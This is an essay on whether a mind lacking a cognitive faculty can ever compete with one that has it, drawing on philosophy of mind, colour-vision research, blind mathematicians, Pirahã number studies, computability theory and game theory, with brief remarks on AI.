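# Can a Mind That Lacks a Faculty Compete with One That Has It?

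## What the argument claims and what it needs to be true

According to the missing-faculty argument, a mind that lacks a cognitive faculty can never compete with a mind that has it, no matter how long it thinks or how many of its kind think together. A faculty here is a capacity for a type of mental operation, such as language, recursion or picturing things, as distinct from skill in using it. People who make the argument usually begin by comparing apes with humans, or ordinary people with great mathematicians. Many end with artificial intelligence, which may have faculties that people lack. The disagreement about animals is much older than computers. Descartes thought reason set humans apart, while Darwin, in a passage quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, denied any fundamental difference between the mental faculties of humans and those of the higher animals.

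Set out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. Some minds have a faculty that other minds lack altogether.
2. No amount of time, numbers, teaching or tools makes up for the lack.
3. The contests that matter turn on that faculty.
4. So a mind that lacks the faculty cannot compete with one that has it.
5. AI has, or will have, faculties that people lack, so people will be unable to compete with it.

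Each of the first three steps is a claim about the world that could be false even if the other two are true. Step 4 follows from them only if "compete" means the same thing throughout. Step 5 needs its own evidence, because showing that apes lack something people have does not show that people lack something a machine has. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, states this step cautiously, starting from a qualitative gap between people and chimpanzees and claiming only that a similar gap "could still open up" between AI and people. Even step 1 is unsettled for AI. In *Are there cognitive realms?*, the essayist tsvibt (2022) asks whether radically distinct and unbounded modes of thinking exist, and admits to not knowing.

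### Difference in degree and difference in kind

The philosopher Mortimer Adler, in *Intellect* (republished 2020), gives the usual definitions. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as with a long runway and a short one. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks entirely, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. Adler divides differences in kind into superficial and radical ones. Ice, water and vapour differ only superficially in kind, because a difference of degree in the motion of their molecules explains their other differences. A radical difference in kind would have no such explanation.

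These definitions are enough for step 1 but fall well short of what step 2 needs. In *Identity and "The Difference"*, a commentary on an earlier book of Adler's, Judith Economos (1968) noticed that a difference in kind defined this way amounts to very little, since a man with two whole arms differs in kind from a man with one. Unlike an even number, which could never have been odd, the man with one arm merely happens to lack the other, and a prosthesis may do much of what the missing arm would do. Step 2 needs a lack that nothing can compensate for, which leaves four things to test.

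- Time: would the mind get there if it could go on for as long as it liked?
- Numbers: would many minds like it get there together?
- Teaching: could a mind that has the faculty pass on a method that works without it?
- Tools: could a notebook, an instrument or a machine do the missing part?

For the purposes of the argument, the difference is one of kind only if all four answers are no; otherwise it is one of degree, though the degree may be enormous.

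The cause of the lack does not matter to these tests. An animal that can hold fewer than four items in memory cannot recognise the pattern ABAB, an example that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes from Cantlon and Piantadosi. Adler would have to call this difference superficial, since a little more memory would remove it, but the animal still cannot recognise the pattern. A tool helps only a mind that already has the faculties to use it. A person with an equally poor memory could write the letters down, but the animal cannot write.

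The tools test also has a loophole. A colour-blind fruit picker can buy a colour meter, but can also hire an assistant who sees colour. If the assistant counts as a tool, no lack ever counts, and people can "do" whatever an AI does by asking it to. The same difficulty arises in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* explains that Bostrom describes a machine that thinks better than people, and so can do intellectual tasks they cannot do in practice, as well as machines that are only faster or more numerous. These machines differ in what they can do directly, but not in what they can do indirectly, since each could eventually lead to the others. By that indirect standard, two minds that can each build other minds hardly differ in kind. It is sensible to draw the line at control, because a meter's owner decides what to do with the reading, whereas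 an assistant with its own aims is another competitor.

### Two fruit pickers

A small example shows how the tests work. The orchard and its numbers are invented; the research on colour vision is real.

Half the fruit in an orchard is ripe and red, and half is unripe and green. The two kinds are identical in brightness, size, smell and firmness, which is unrealistic. One picker sees the difference in colour and picks 60 ripe fruits an hour. Her neighbour, who is red-green colour-blind, also picks 60 fruits an hour, but about 30 of them are green and he cannot tell which. The buyer takes crates of ten and refuses any crate with a green fruit in it. The colour-blind picker fills an acceptable crate by chance, on average once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts. Working longer hours does not improve that rate. If a thousand colour-blind pickers each filled a crate, about one crate would be good, and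 none of them could tell which. A lecture on the colour red would not help them either.

The argument is much weaker when fruit can be smelled as well as seen. Several species of American monkey include both colour-blind individuals and individuals with full colour vision. Among wild capuchins, *Fruit scent and observer colour vision shape food-selection strategies* recorded sniffing in 38.8% of data points for the colour-blind animals and 28.6% for the others. *Anatomy and dietary specialization influence sensory behaviour among sympatric primates* found that colour-blind monkeys also bit into fruit and rejected it more often, particularly when its colour did not stand out. They may not have much missing information to make up for. *Little information loss with red-green color deficient vision in natural environments* estimates the loss at 4% to 11% of the information in a natural scene,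 though the estimate depends on the noise assumed in the eye's receptors.

Suppose the colour-blind picker in the artificial orchard gets a meter that beeps when he holds it against something red. He now fills every crate correctly, but testing each fruit slows him to 20 ripe fruits an hour. The difference in kind between the two pickers has become a difference in degree, with the other picker working three times as fast.

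A real meter would not replace everything that colour vision does. Bompas, Kendall and Sumner (2013), in *Spotting fruit versus picking fruit*, had people with normal and deficient colour vision look for pieces of fruit in a bush from 1, 4, 8 and 12 metres away. Normal colour vision gave the largest advantage at 12 metres. A meter that has to touch the fruit can help someone judge it but not spot it from a distance. "The faculty" in step 1 may be several abilities, only some of which a tool supplies.

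### Four things "compete" can mean

The weakest standard for competing is to match the rival's results eventually. The argument fails by this standard, because the colour-blind picker with a meter can match an hour of his neighbour's work in three hours, and three pickers like him can match it in one.

Avoiding defeat is harder, because a rival is present and speed matters. Suppose both pickers work one tree with 60 ripe fruits, and whoever picks more wins a prize. Together they pick 80 an hour, so the tree is bare after 45 minutes and the colour-blind picker loses 45 to 15. His meter works as well as before, but this time the argument succeeds, though only because the contest depends on telling red from green quickly. If the buyer wanted cattle feed and paid by weight, ripe or not, the colour-blind picker would match his rival at 60 fruits an hour without a meter. He would be just as colour-blind,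 but step 3 would no longer hold.

Evidence from monkeys suggests that step 3 can fail outside an invented orchard too. In captivity, colour-sighted monkeys of some species find red and orange targets more efficiently, but field researchers have struggled to find the same advantage in the wild. *Group benefit associated with polymorphic trichromacy in a Malagasy primate* lists studies of American monkeys that found no difference in energy intake or in success at finding food patches, and long-term records of capuchins that show no difference in reproductive success. However, *Color vision and niche partitioning in a diverse neotropical primate community* cites work by Melin and colleagues in Costa Rica in which colour-sighted capuchins ate conspicuously coloured fruit at a higher rate. Colour vision seems to help with such fruit, but its effect on lifetime feeding and reproduction is hard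 to detect.

A mind that loses to a rival may still survive beside it. Suppose the orchard also has nut trees, where colour doesn't matter. The colour-blind picker gathers 20 nuts an hour and his neighbour gathers 30. If a person can live on 60 nuts a day, he has enough after three hours, even if he loses every contest for fruit. If she fences off the nut trees, he may starve. Whether she does depends on what she wants and what she can seize, and her colour vision doesn't determine either.

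That leaves bargaining, which works without the meter. In an hour the colour-sighted picker can produce 60 ripe fruits or 30 nuts, so she gives up two fruits for each nut she gathers. Her neighbour gives up no saleable fruit when he gathers nuts. Suppose they agree to trade one and a half fruits per nut and both work eight hours. He gathers 160 nuts and trades her 80 of them for 120 fruits. She picks 480 fruits, so she ends up with 360 fruits and 80 nuts. Gathering those nuts herself would have taken two hours and forty minutes and left her with 320 fruits. Trading therefore leaves her 40 fruits better off, even though he is slower than she is at both tasks. Economists explain such gains by comparative advantage, which the colour-blind picker has in nuts because he gives up less than she does to gather them.

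His lack of a meter still affects the terms of trade. She gains as long as she gives fewer than two fruits per nut, and with no other way to get ripe fruit, he might have to accept almost none for his nuts. Owning a meter would improve his bargain even if he never switched it on, because he could pick 20 fruits in the time it takes him to gather 20 nuts and would have no reason to accept less than one fruit per nut.

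This kind of specialisation may have a counterpart in nature. *Importance of Achromatic Contrast in Short-Range Fruit Foraging of Primates* notes that colour-blind monkeys had the advantage in catching insects in some field observations. *Spatial visual function in anomalous trichromats* mentions suggestions, made since the Second World War, that colour-deficient observers could often see through camouflage that deceived everyone else. Step 1 does not guarantee that all the advantages lie on one side.

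### Finite automata, Turing machines and universality

A common reply to step 2, drawn from computer science, is that a person with enough paper can already carry out any computation, so no other mind can have a type of thinking that is permanently closed to people. We need three terms to judge this reply.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads symbols one at a time, and each symbol and the current state determine the next state. With two states, it can check whether a string contains an even number of zeros by switching states at each zero. But no finite automaton can check, for strings of every length, whether a run of a's is followed by equally many b's. If there are more a's than states, the machine must be in the same state after two different numbers of a's, so it cannot distinguish those counts.

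This lack remains under three of the four tests. With more time, the machine only repeats the same states. Adding more machines does not help, because ten automata with ten states each are equivalent to one automaton with ten billion states, which is still finite. Teaching changes the machine's rules but not its number of states.

A tool can remove a provable difference in kind between machines if it gives them enough memory to read and write. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* that a finite-state machine stays in the same class if its tool also has finite memory and a finite set of commands. The machine and tool together are equivalent to a larger automaton, each of whose states pairs a state of the machine with a state of the tool. But a single tape of unlimited length, which the machine can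 read and write one square at a time, is enough to make any computation possible. They compared machines with and without a tape on checking whether two strings of n binary digits match. Without a tape, a machine needs at least 2ⁿ states, more than a million for strings of 20 digits, whereas one small machine with a tape handles every length.

An automaton with such a tape is essentially a Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. At each step it reads one square, and its current state and the symbol there determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that adds. It represents a number n as n + 1 ones, so the sum 3 + 4 starts out as four ones, a zero and five ones. The machine erases the first one, replaces the zero with a one, then goes back and erases another one. The eight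 remaining ones represent 7, and the same few rules add numbers of any size. Turing modelled the machine on a person calculating on paper, who has finitely many states of mind and can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance.

Turing also showed how to build one machine that reads a description of any other from its tape and imitates it step by step. Such a machine is called universal because, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any machine can. It still cannot solve every problem, because no Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Some writers extend universality to explanations and hold that a universal mind could understand anything that any mind understands. The mathematics does not prove this further claim.

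The condition "enough time and memory" is demanding, because some computable functions would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Every brain and every computer is finite, so strictly speaking each is a very large finite automaton. Calling one universal describes what it could do with unlimited memory.

Language models are the clearest example of how little universality guarantees. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, pointed out that a deterministic model which reads only a bounded stretch of text is a finite automaton, then gave one an external memory and had it simulate a universal Turing machine exactly, without changing the model. Intermediate text can also serve as the memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys proofs that transformers, the networks behind most current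 language models, can simulate any Turing machine if they can write out an unlimited number of steps. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, found a prompt under which a trained model correctly executed all 1,857 rules of a universal system. They then got the same result from untrained networks with random weights, by learning a code that translates the system's symbols into the network's inputs and its outputs back into symbols. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but adds nothing to what it can compute in principle. Answering the missing-faculty argument by saying that people are universal therefore credits them only with a property shared by an untrained network, which cannot write a sentence.

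## Whether a missing faculty puts truths out of reach: philosophers from Darwin to the present

Being able to carry out any computation is different from being able to understand any truth, which philosophers have argued about for far longer. If lacking a faculty can put some truths permanently out of a creature's reach, then at least part of step 2 is right, because no amount of time, numbers, teaching or tools would make up for the lack.

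### Darwin's ape

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin called the difference in mind between people and the higher animals "certainly one of degree and not of kind". His main evidence was that other animals have the faculties people boast of, such as memory, curiosity, imitation and reason, at least in an early form. He also argued that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape, which countless intermediate animals fill, is much wider than the gap between an ape and a person.

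Darwin's opponents named different abilities that they thought only humans had. Archbishop Sumner held that only humans are capable of progressive improvement. The Duke of Argyll thought that only humans make tools for a special purpose, and that this put an immeasurable gulf between them and the animals. Darwin had collected more than twenty such claims, and thought their number and variety showed how hard it was to draw the line at all. He answered Argyll with John Lubbock's suggestion that the first people to use flints would have splintered some by accident and then used the sharp pieces. From there, Darwin argued, it was a small step to breaking flints on purpose.

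Darwin nevertheless accepted that some things are beyond an ape. He imagined an ape that could judge its own case dispassionately, and thought it would admit that it could break open nuts with a stone but could not conceive of shaping the stone into a tool, let alone solve a mathematical problem. Darwin argued that explaining such differences requires no wholly new type of mental power. If people do have some powers of their own, such as abstraction, he suspected that these were by-products of other advanced faculties, which in turn resulted mainly from the long use of language.

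So the degree thesis is consistent with step 2. It explains how minds came to differ over many generations, but a series of small steps between two species does not enable any living member of one to become like the other.

If anything, the thesis that a missing faculty puts truths out of reach gives people a reason to expect limits of their own. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) quote an 1881 letter in which Darwin doubted whether the convictions of the human mind could be trusted, since that mind had developed from the minds of lower animals. He asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey.

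### Davidson's argument about translation

A mind that understood truths closed to people would presumably have concepts that people could not express. Donald Davidson thought this idea made much less sense than it seems to. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued that nobody can make sense of a completely alien conceptual scheme, one whose language we could not translate at all. Conceptual schemes are the systems of categories with which minds are supposed to organise experience.

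1. Having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language. Two minds therefore have different schemes only if nobody can translate the language of one into the language of the other.
2. To count an untranslatable activity as a language at all, we would need some test of what a language is that does not rely on translation.
3. Perhaps a language is whatever organises the world, or experience. But organising requires a number of separate things to arrange. Someone can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be baffled by an order to organise the closet itself and leave its contents alone. A language that sorted the objects and events we know would be very like ours.
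4. Perhaps a language is whatever fits the evidence. But for a theory to fit all the evidence there could ever be is just for it to be true. An alien scheme would then be one that is largely true but untranslatable.
5. We have no grasp of truth, as applied to a language, that is independent of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement about each of its sentences, such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of the statement translates the German sentence into English.
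6. "Largely true but untranslatable" is therefore no test that we understand.

Davidson treats partial failure of translation differently from total failure. An interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of the speaker's words together, and can begin only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. In Davidson's example, a companion watches a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. He may have mistaken one type of boat for the other, but if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more probably uses the word "yawl" differently than we do. Because we agree with him about most things, we can make sense of either possibility, but no general principle forces us to attribute such a difference to concepts rather than beliefs.

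Davidson also considered how an untranslatable language might arise gradually. Suppose people can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He replied that we would have to ask how we knew that the Saturnian was translating anything, and would start to doubt our translation of Saturnian. This seems too hasty, because success that others can see is evidence of understanding, even for someone who could never share that understanding. A child can have good reason to think that her mother follows an engineering lecture that means nothing to the child, because her mother comes home and repairs the boiler.

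In any case, Davidson's argument does little to weaken step 2, because he set aside what he called "possible asymmetries", in which translation works in only one direction. The relation between apes and people is much like this, since a person can describe in English a good deal of what an ape knows about nuts, but no ape can convey any algebra. Step 2 also doesn't require translation to fail completely. A missing faculty might affect only a few subjects, and Davidson allowed that we can understand breakdowns of translation when they are local enough. He does give a reason to doubt that two minds could converse yet live in wholly different worlds, which is that they must agree about a great deal if they can interpret each other.

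### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by accusing Davidson of a form of idealism, the view that reality depends in some way on minds. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates the thesis Nagel had in mind as the claim that, necessarily, if something exists, then there could be someone who counts as one of us and conceives that it exists. To count as "one of us" is to have mental capacities not significantly better or worse than Nagel's.

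Nagel imagined people with a permanent mental age of nine. They talk, hold beliefs and agree with other adults about most everyday things, but they can never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If they were the only people in the world, relativity would still be true. If one of them took up philosophy and suggested that some truths lay beyond anything they could ever understand, he would be right, and Davidson's argument against him would fail.

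We can next imagine beings who stand to us as we stand to the nine-year-olds. They could truly say that there are things we cannot conceive. If the world were the same but without these beings, what they would have said would still be true. Thomas, in *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos*, writes that limits on what we can know are no reason to "cut reality down to our size".

Much depends on what "could understand" means. Ordinary nine-year-olds could, in one sense, understand relativity, because they may grow up and study physics. Nagel's example works because the people in it have a mental age of nine permanently. A defender of the thesis might argue that people could improve by small steps until they understood whatever the higher beings understand, but after enough steps, the person who understood would no longer count as one of us.

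Nagel argues convincingly that a limited mind cannot infer from its own limits that no truths lie beyond them. It does not follow that lacking those truths would put it at a disadvantage that nothing could remedy. A nine-year-old who cannot be taught relativity can still get much of the theory's practical benefit from a satellite navigation receiver, which depends on relativistic clock corrections. But somebody has to design the satellites, and in a world populated only by Nagel's nine-year-olds, probably nobody would. Their best hope of getting such a tool would be a more capable mind willing to supply it, and a rival might refuse.

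### Cognitive closure

Nagel argued that there could be truths beyond us, and other philosophers have tried to identify some of them. The linguist Noam Chomsky divided questions into problems, which human minds can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a similar view, which he called epistemic boundedness. The general case for this view starts from biology. Rats and monkeys can clearly think some thoughts and not others, and it would be surprising if the human brain, which also evolved, were the one exception.

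McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, gave the usual definition of cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property, and closed to a theory if they cannot extend to understanding it. A mind's closure to a property does not make the property less real. McGinn also distinguished relative closure, in which some minds can solve a problem and others cannot, from absolute closure, in which no possible mind can solve it. Step 2 needs only relative closure, such as that of armadillos to arithmetic.

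McGinn's clearest example is an imaginary mind that works as David Hume thought all minds do, with every idea a copy of an impression. Such a mind could form no concept of anything it had not perceived, so it could never explain what it saw in terms of atoms or electrons. It might still notice that there was something to explain, but remain mystified forever. Neither more time nor a million other minds like it would help, and no teacher could give it the concept of an electron. An instrument that turned atoms into visible images might help a little, though such a mind could hardly have designed one.

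McGinn thought that people are in this position with regard to consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience, but argued that we can't find this property through either introspection or observation of the brain. Through introspection we are aware of our experiences, but not of how they depend on the brain. When we observe the brain, we perceive it only as something spread out in space, and no arrangement of parts in space seems to explain an experience. He argued that we can't infer the property from what we observe either, because theories built to explain physical observations will only ever introduce more physical properties. For example, we arrived at the concept of a molecule by imagining smaller versions of the objects we see.

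A second argument concerns other animals. A complete theory of how brains produce experience would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. To understand the theory, we would need to grasp what that experience is like, and McGinn, following Nagel, thought we cannot. He concluded that a complete theory must be beyond us.

This is the closest any of these philosophers comes to fully supporting step 2. McGinn even denied that more intelligence would be enough. He wrote that however large our descendants' frontal lobes become, the problem will still defeat them as long as they form their concepts from perception and introspection. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, Fodor described the possibility as being "smart in the wrong way". In a later paper, Nagel called his own position fairly close to McGinn's "but without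 his pessimism".

Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals because a monkey cannot understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer, whereas people understand questions about consciousness well enough to write books about them. McGinn's paper already contains a partial reply, since the Humean mind is puzzled by things it can never explain, and children often grasp a problem before they can grasp its solution. Understanding a question does not guarantee a way to answer it. For example, people understand the question of which programs will ever stop, but no general method can answer it. Still, Dennett's point weakens McGinn's choice of examples. If monkeys are a good guide, the truths people are least able to reach are ones nobody has ever thought to ask about.

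Vlerick and Boudry make a more damaging criticism, based on a distinction between two kinds of understanding. People have representational access to a feature of the world if they can produce a true theory of it, and psychological understanding of a theory if it makes intuitive sense to them. They can have either without the other. Astronomers who believed that the sun goes round the earth had a false theory that made perfect sense to them. Perhaps nobody will ever find it natural that a particle can be in two places at once, yet physicists can use the equations of quantum mechanics to describe how particles behave. In Vlerick and Boudry's view, McGinn shows at most that a true theory of consciousness would never make intuitive sense to people, but he concludes that they could never produce one.

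The distinction also applies to the colour-blind fruit picker. With a meter he can say correctly which fruits are red, although he will never know what red looks like, and a buyer cares only which fruits are red. Most competition depends on representational access, which notation, instruments and experiments extend far beyond what anyone can hold in mind or picture.

Some truths may still be out of reach. The physicists who developed quantum mechanics could do without an intuitive picture because they had mathematics, and an ape has no comparable substitute. Vlerick and Boudry say that they have refuted one argument for closure, but have not shown that the human mind can grasp every truth. The physicist David Deutsch goes much further and holds that people can understand anything that can be explained. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, complains that McGinn's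 thesis is an intuition without a proper argument, and that McGinn ignores the sciences whose limits it is supposed to mark. This is a little harsh on McGinn's 1989 paper, which does contain an argument, though one that relies heavily on what he finds impossible to imagine.

Even if McGinn is right, his example does little to support the missing-faculty argument as a whole. Step 3 requires that a rival can use the unreachable truth. An explanation of how brains produce consciousness would be a great discovery, but knowing it would probably decide few contests.

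### Blind geometers and a man who stopped picturing things

People who lack a common faculty offer a better test than imaginary minds. Geometry, for example, seems to require sight. According to Nautilus' *Why Blind People Are Better at Math*, children's mathematical ability correlates strongly with skill at tasks such as copying designs and solving picture puzzles, and mental arithmetic activates parts of the brain involved in vision. These findings come largely from sighted people, so they show only how sighted people usually do mathematics.

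Bernard Morin, a French geometer who was completely blind by the age of six, is best known for showing how to turn a sphere inside out. The surface may pass through itself, but it must never tear or form a sharp crease. The obvious method, pushing the top and bottom through each other, leaves a loop around the middle that tightens into a crease. Stephen Smale had proved in 1959 that a solution exists, but extracting a procedure from his proof seemed too complicated. *The World of Blind Mathematicians* (Notices of the American Mathematical Society, 2002) describes how Morin developed one from an unpublished idea of Arnold Shapiro's and a simplification suggested by the physicist Marcel Froissart. Morin first exhibited it in 1967.

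He also made clay models of the intermediate stages, by touch, to show a sighted colleague how to draw them on the blackboard. Another mathematician, Charles Pugh, built chicken-wire versions from photographs of the clay models, and measurements of the wire went into a well-known computer-animated film of 1976.

Morin was one of several accomplished blind mathematicians. Emmanuel Giroux, blind since the age of eleven, remarks that most blind mathematicians work in geometry. Leonhard Euler produced around 850 works, half of them after he lost his sight. Nearly all these mathematicians could see when they were young, which might have given them images to draw on. But Nicholas Saunderson, who went blind in his first year of life, held Newton's old professorship at Cambridge and invented a device for calculating by touch.

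More surprisingly, compensation fails in long calculations. A person writing Braille by hand punches holes in paper and has to turn the sheet over to read them, so keeping track of many lines of algebra is slow and awkward. Giroux prefers geometry because its information is concentrated enough to keep in mind. Morin said that he was never good at computing and that blindness made this worse. A colleague did a long calculation to check a plus or minus sign in Morin's thesis and asked how Morin had obtained it. He answered that he had done it "by feeling the weight of the thing". Lawrence Baggett, who has been blind since he was five, never learned the standard method of long division because it was too clumsy in Braille, and worked out his own methods. He became an analyst and says that he has never been very good at geometry.

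These careers are evidence against any version of step 2 on which blindness puts geometry out of reach. They are selected successes, so they don't show how the average blind student does. They also show how easily one can misidentify the faculty that a task needs. Geometry needs some way of reasoning about shapes in space, which Morin had in abundance and had acquired largely through his hands. Other people's help mattered as well. Lev Pontryagin, who went blind at fourteen, relied on his mother to read him scientific works. She knew no mathematics, so they made up names for the symbols, such as "tails down" for the intersection of two sets. This kind of help depends on language, so an ape could not use it.

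Giroux doubts that geometry requires the ability to picture things, whether or not one can see, and says that pictures are a way of representing mathematical objects but not a way of thinking about them. Louis Antoine, who lost his sight in the First World War, discovered a strange set of points in space now known as Antoine's necklace, and proved that it could be used to build an equally strange sphere. When Morin asked him what the sphere looked like, Antoine said that he could not visualise it. His proof still gave him representational access to it, in Vlerick and Boudry's sense.

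Some people with normal sight have no voluntary mental imagery, a condition called aphantasia. In 2010 the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues described a man, known as MX, who had abruptly lost the ability to picture things. He reported almost no imagery on questionnaires, yet performed normally on standard tests of visual imagery and visual memory. When he tried to imagine faces, brain scans showed less activity than usual towards the back of the brain and more towards the front, which suggested that he was using a different strategy. If he had lost the faculty, tests designed to measure it did not detect the loss. But MX may have formed images without being aware of them, and one case is limited evidence.

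### Matching spools without number words

The Pirahã are a group of about 700 hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon whose language has no words for exact numbers. In 2004 Peter Gordon reported that they made mistakes even when asked to match a line of objects in front of them with a line of their own, and that the mistakes grew with the number of objects. His results suggested that people without number words might lack the idea of an exact quantity above three.

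Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, repeated the work with more people and a more uniform procedure. They first tested the number words. When they put down spools of thread one at a time, every speaker used *hói* for a single spool. But when they started with ten spools and took them away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six, so the word seems to mean something closer to "few" than to "one".

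The researchers then showed 14 adults various numbers of spools and asked them to put out the same number of balloons. In the easiest task, the spools stayed in view in an even line. In other tasks, the spools were in irregular groups, in a line running away from the participant, or hidden behind a folder after the participant had seen them. In the last task, which nine people did, an experimenter dropped the spools one by one into a cup.

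In *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, Caleb Everett (2013) describes a retest of three of these tasks with 14 other Pirahã. The two sets of results match exactly on the harder tasks but differ sharply on the easiest one.

| Task | Correct in Frank and colleagues | Correct in the retest described by Everett |
|---|---|---|
| Even line, in view | 54 of 56 (96%) | 32 of 56 (57%) |
| Irregular groups, in view | 50 of 56 (89%) | not retested |
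| Line running away from the participant | 24 of 56 (43%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Line hidden after viewing | 24 of 56 (43%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 (33%) | not retested |

Frank and colleagues explain their results by what each task demands. Someone who can see an even line of spools only needs to put one balloon beside each spool, without knowing the total. Once the spools are out of sight, the participant has to remember an exact quantity, and the Pirahã relied on estimates instead. Their typical error was about 15% to 20% of the quantity, or one and a half to two spools in ten. The researchers concluded that number words are a technology for storing exact quantities and carrying them from one place or time to another, and that they do not create the idea of exactness.

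The disagreement over the easiest task matters because it concerns whether people without number words can reliably match quantities they can see. Everett thinks it highly improbable that the people in the retest were merely confused, since a fluent translator took part and the errors had the regular pattern that estimation produces. He looks to differences between villages for an explanation. He also tried tasks based on familiar actions, in which ten Pirahã had to copy a number of stomps or paddle strokes. All of them copied a single stomp correctly, but when he stomped five times they stomped 6.5 times on average. He ran only a few dozen of these trials, all in one day.

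Both teams agree that the Pirahã's exact memory for larger quantities fails. That failure does not look like a missing faculty. Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), in *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, found that Americans who were kept from counting performed much like the Pirahã on such tasks. The lack would also fail at least one of the four tests of step 2. Ten people could match ten hidden spools without numbers if each watched one spool go into the cup and then put down one balloon. One person could do it alone by setting aside a pebble for every spool.

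The evidence on teaching is less clear. Everett notes that many attempts to teach the Pirahã arithmetic have failed, but he does not suggest that they are incapable of learning it. The failures might reflect how little use they have for it. Evidence from other Amazonian peoples suggests that learning number words makes a large difference. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work by Pitt and colleagues among the Tsimane' of Bolivia. The Tsimane' language can express large numbers, but some speakers count only to about 20, while others reach 40 or beyond. On the harder matching tasks, those with the lower limit appeared to switch from exact answers to estimates once the quantity exceeded it.

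Da Silva Sinha and colleagues tested 12 speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with twenty number words, on quantities up to 20. The Awetý speakers had little exposure to formal mathematics, but did about as well on the non-verbal tasks as 12 Portuguese speakers, all of whom had some schooling. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a modest difference. It also cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of practice, since people who have a use for exact quantities are likely both to keep number words in their language and to get better at using them.

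## When a simple player can hold its own against a complex one: results in game theory since 1928

Step 3 of the missing-faculty argument requires that the contests that matter depend on the missing faculty. People without number words may lose a counting contest, but they can still toss a coin, and in some contests that is the best anyone can do. Game theory, the mathematical study of how players should act when each one's result depends on what the others do, gives exact conditions under which a very simple player can hold its own against a far more complex one.

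### Matching pennies

Anna and Ben each hide a penny under one hand, heads up or tails up, and uncover them together. If the coins match, Anna takes both, and if they differ, Ben does. Ben is much more intelligent than Anna. He has studied all her past choices and can usually guess the next one. But if Anna tosses her penny instead of choosing, and doesn't look at it, studying her choices doesn't help him guess. Her coin matches his half the time whatever he does, so on average she breaks even. After 100 rounds either of them could easily be ten pennies ahead, but only by luck.

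In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which shows that every zero-sum game between two players with finitely many strategies has a value. One player can guarantee at least that result on average, and the other can guarantee to concede no more. To do so, a player often has to choose at random in the right proportions. The guarantee holds however intelligent the opponent is, because the calculation already allows for the worst that any opponent could do.

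The value may be a loss, however. Suppose Ben proposes new stakes. Anna wins three pennies when both coins show heads and one penny when both show tails, and Ben wins two pennies whenever they differ. These stakes favour Ben, though they look fair, because he can show heads at random in three rounds out of eight. If Anna shows heads, she wins 3 pennies with probability 3/8 and loses 2 with probability 5/8, an average loss of an eighth of a penny. If she shows tails, she wins 1 with probability 5/8 and loses 2 with probability 3/8, which gives the same average loss. Tossing a fair coin no longer protects her either, since Ben could show tails every time and win an average of half a penny a round. Her best defence is to show heads at random three-eighths of the time, for example whenever exactly one of three tossed coins lands heads, which limits her average loss to an eighth of a penny a round.

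So Anna has to know the stakes and do some algebra, or learn the answer from someone who has done so. In larger games the algebra is infeasible. Chess also has a value, but it is far too big for anyone to compute a strategy that guarantees that value.

### Copying a player who understands the game

A player who doesn't know the stakes can sometimes keep up by copying her opponent. In *Playing Games Without Observing Payoffs*, Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz (2010) studied symmetric two-player games, in which both players have the same moves and swapping places swaps their results. One player may know everything about the game, while the other sees his moves but never finds out who has won a round. Feldman and colleagues proved that she can still nearly match his score over many rounds.

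Copying can achieve this because the game is symmetric. If Fla against Tak comes up about as often as Tak against Fla, and the same holds for every other pair of moves, the wins and losses cancel, whatever the payoffs are. She has to copy with some care, because an opponent who knew she always repeated his last move could plan a move to beat it. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) extended the result to a class of games in which each move also changes the situation the players face next.

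A cruder form of copying did surprisingly well against people. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) describes an experiment in which a person and a computer program played two competing firms. On average, people easily beat every program except one, which copied whichever player had earned more in the previous round.

Duersch and colleagues then worked out how badly this rule could do against an opponent who knows the rule and never makes a mistake. In any symmetric game with two moves, the opponent's total lead never exceeds the largest lead available in a single round, however many rounds they play. In the game of chicken, for instance, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 3 points if both swerve and nothing if neither does. If only one swerves, the one who drives straight gets 4 and the other gets 1. Against an imitator who swerves, the opponent can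 drive straight once and take a lead of 3. The imitator then copies her and drives straight in every later round, so she can't extend the lead.

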